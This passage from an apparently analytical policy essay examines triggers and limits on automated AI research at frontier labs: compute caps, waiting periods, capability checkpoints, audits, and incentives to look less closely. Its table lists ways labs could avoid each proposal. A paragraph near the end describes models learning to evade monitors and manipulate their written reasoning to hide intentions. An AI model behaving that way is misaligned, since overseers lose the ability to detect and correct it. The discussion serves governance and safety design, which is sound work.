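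The estimate of two to three days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 additional technical staff, including several senior leaders, are moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. If this work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk even if the next model arrives on almost the same date as before. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which of the 18,000 issues were serious, and how well the new defences perform in tests.

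### No agreed number for automation

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when their results were bad enough to act on. Bodkin and colleagues raise the main objection about AI's growing role in research, which is that neither company has proposed values at which its automation figures would trigger limits. OpenAI can report 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and later 6 or 20, and none of these figures would require it to act.

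Anthropic has a threshold for automated research, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has crossed it. Constantin writes that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it meets the threshold, although its wording to investors was weaker. Whether or not the company has crossed the threshold, its policy does not require it to stop.

People inside the companies have also pressed for something firmer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' safety frameworks to be mandatory and enforced by auditors,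 government agencies and international bodies. Enforcement would make the frameworks harder to ignore, but it would not supply the missing numbers.

Several proposals would oblige a lab to limit or delay its work. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues suggested capping the computing power a lab may use for capabilities research and requiring a lag before a new model may do AI research. Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, proposed capability checkpoints, which are levels of ability that a lab may not pass until its safety work has caught up. The November essay added a waiting period. Bodkin and colleagues would use their comprehension audits to pause any work that the responsible staff can't explain.

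The last column of this table is not part of the proposals. It contains the likeliest ways around each one.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What the lab must do | How a lab might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Capabilities research uses its full allowance of computing | Run no more of it until the next period | Label the work as safety research or product development |
| Waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Keep the model out of capabilities research for a fixed time | Improve its models in steps too small to count |
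| Capability checkpoint | A model reaches a set level of ability | Improve safety and security before going further | Put less effort into getting the model's best performance |
| Comprehension audit | Staff can't explain their work | Pause that work until they can | Coach staff for the meeting |

Lifland prefers compute caps to checkpoints. To enforce a checkpoint, someone has to decide whether safety has improved enough, and Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Computing power is easier to count. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because leaving the decision to companies that profit from them would be worse.

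A number that is easy to check may have little to do with the danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One interviewee, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

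A fixed cap on compute, for example, becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as useful every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year. A lab that stays at the cap would then have three times as much effective computing after one year and nine times after two. To hold effective computing constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year. Someone would have to estimate the gain in efficiency to set each new cap, which requires the judgement that the cap was supposed to avoid.

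This is a good argument against leaving a number unchanged for years, but a weaker one against having a number at all. A trigger can be useful without measuring the risk exactly, if crossing it imposes a temporary limit and forces a decision. For example, a lab could commit to stop expanding its agents' permissions whenever experts review less than 90% of changes to the training pipeline. The board would then have 30 days to restore the review rate or explain to the auditor why a lower one is safe. The 90% is arbitrary, but someone would have to defend letting the rate fall to 50%. The lab should be able to tighten a trigger at any time, but loosen it only when the lab is far from crossing it.

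A trigger at one company, or in one country, has limited effect if others carry on. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. Amodei's September plan also includes coordination with China, but he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### The incentive to look less closely

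When a bad result has consequences for a lab, the lab has a reason to avoid finding it, and the law can unintentionally strengthen that reason. SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment of internal risk, so a company that does few assessments has little to report. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it, so a company that notices a serious incident months late can still meet the deadline.

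Penalties may also be too small to matter. If an honest test would delay a product by a month, and the delay would cost $100 million (an invented figure), a $1 million fine, even if certain, would take away only 1% of the gain from skipping the test. Anthropic went public in November, and its share price now reacts to such decisions as well.

A lab can produce a lower score without falsifying anything, for instance by using a smaller token budget or keeping a saturated test. Each choice has an innocent explanation, such as cost or consistency with earlier results, so the lab should commit to its choices before it sees the score.

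Training a model to score well on a safety measure can be more dangerous than not measuring. If a lab repeatedly trains away whatever its monitor flags, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep misbehaving. Labs rely heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning, but Pachocki warns that this method is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Fewer flags could therefore mean that a model is behaving better or that it is hiding its intentions better. To tell which, a lab needs an independent group to run some tests that its training teams never see.

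The most promising remedies take the choice of what to measure away from people with something to lose from a bad result. Hadfield and Clark (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, want governments to license private regulators and require AI developers to submit to their checks. A licence gives the government some power over an auditor who is too lenient, though the auditor could still depend on the lab for fees. Embedded evaluators could notice when a lab cancels a test, as Anthropic did with METR's planned check of its computing. A simple accounting rule would also help. If a required measurement is missing or late, the lab would treat the indicator as having crossed its trigger until someone takes the measurement, so skipping a test would never be better for the lab than failing it.

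Competition can reward openness. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This works only for practices that recruits can see from outside. A lab that keeps the results of a thorough shutdown drill to itself gains no recruiting advantage from the drill, so boards and auditors have to ask for the results.
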